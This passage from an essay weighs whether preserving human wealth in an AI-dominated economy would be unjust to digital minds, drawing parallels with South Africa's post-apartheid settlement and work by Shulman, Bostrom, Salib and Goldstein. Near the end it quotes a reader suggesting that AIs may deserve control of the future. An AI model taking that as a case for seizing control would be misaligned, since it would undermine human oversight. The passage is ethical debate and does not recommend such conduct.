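How much of most goods a person can buy depends on their absolute wealth. A person with 6.7 times as much money can buy much more food, medicine and entertainment, all of which AIs would probably make cheaper. Land is different because its supply is fixed. If land prices in the example rose in line with total wealth, they would rise 190-fold, and a human without land could afford about one twenty-eighth as much of it as before. People who already owned their homes would be fine unless they had to pay taxes based on the new prices. Political influence also depends on relative wealth, and 3.5 per cent of all wealth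 would not buy much influence if the other 96.5 per cent belonged to voters with different interests.

### Would such a deal be unjust to digital minds?

Critics of the South African settlement object that it left undeserved wealth with people who had benefited from oppression. A deal that preserved human wealth could face the same objection if digital minds can be wronged. Salib and Goldstein set that question aside because their argument depends only on how AIs behave. Shulman and Bostrom assume that some digital minds could matter morally, and argue that some of them might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They could need fewer resources to stay alive, live through many subjective years in one calendar year, and perhaps feel pleasures more intense than any human has felt.

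Shulman and Bostrom show that even ordinary moral principles could make it hard for a human minority to keep its resources. If every mind had an equal right to a basic income, a fast-growing population of digital minds would push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If payments instead went where they did the most good, a government might have to choose between giving a human an extra day of life and giving a digital mind an extra year. A simple utilitarian would go further and conclude that humans ought to hand over everything, even if they died out as a result, though most moral theories do not demand this.

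*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper conflates two kinds of claim. The first is that a single digital mind might benefit more than any human from the same resources. The second is that a billion digital minds might outweigh a human merely because there are so many. Someone who denies that small claims add up across individuals can resist the argument from numbers but not the one from individual need. Poor black South Africans could make both arguments against white wealth, since they were more numerous and each was much worse off.

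Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Because the economy would be enormous, they think this might be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything. Whether the human share would count as a privilege depends on the population. With 1,000 digital minds for every human, humans would get about a tenth of the average share per head. They would get more than an equal share only if digital minds outnumbered them by over 10,000 to one. In South Africa, by contrast, whites were 13 per cent of the population in 1993 and held about 86 per cent of the combined wealth of whites and Africans. Terreblanche's complaint about distribution would have little force against a minority that kept 0.01 per cent of resources, but it would apply fully to humans who tried to live off rent from the whole digital economy.

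Whether rich humans owed digital minds a debt would also depend on how they had made their money. Terreblanche argued that white wealth carried a debt because it rested on cheap, coerced labour. Much the same reasoning would apply to humans who had grown rich by owning digital minds that could suffer and had no right to refuse work or keep their pay, but not to humans who had grown rich before digital minds existed. The conquest critique fits less well, because no digital people lived on the land before humans took it. But its objection to the constitution would still apply, since the digital majority would be living under rules that its former owners had written.

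Some of those rules would probably restrict copying. Salib and Goldstein do not think AIs should have a right to reproduce, mainly for safety reasons. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, they would surely limit this or require parents to show that they could support the children. They conclude that similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory. The comparison is reasonable, but limits on copying would also determine how many AI voters there were. South Africa's white government tried to shrink the African electorate by assigning Africans to homelands, and a human government could use a copying limit for the same purpose.

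Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over equally deserving digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They answer that digital minds may differ from humans in ways that justify different treatment, but that this would not apply to a computer emulation of a human brain, or to a mind whose needs were greater than a human's. They still consider it defensible for humans to keep their property as a practical compromise, because the moral questions are so uncertain and both sides would lose so much in a conflict. They point out that most societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the British royal family. A reader commenting on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* goes further, suggesting that AIs may deserve control of the future just as children do, in which case a shrinking human share need not be bad.

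The compromise would be most secure if humans designed digital minds to approve of human property, because nobody would then have to force or bribe the majority into accepting it. This method is also the most troubling part of the compromise. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with parents genetically engineering their children to hold particular opinions, which most people would find more objectionable than ordinary upbringing. Critics of South Africa's settlement complain that the ANC's leaders conceded too much without consulting their followers, but those followers could object afterwards, and many did. Digital minds built to approve of the terms would never object, so their consent would be very weak evidence that the terms were fair.
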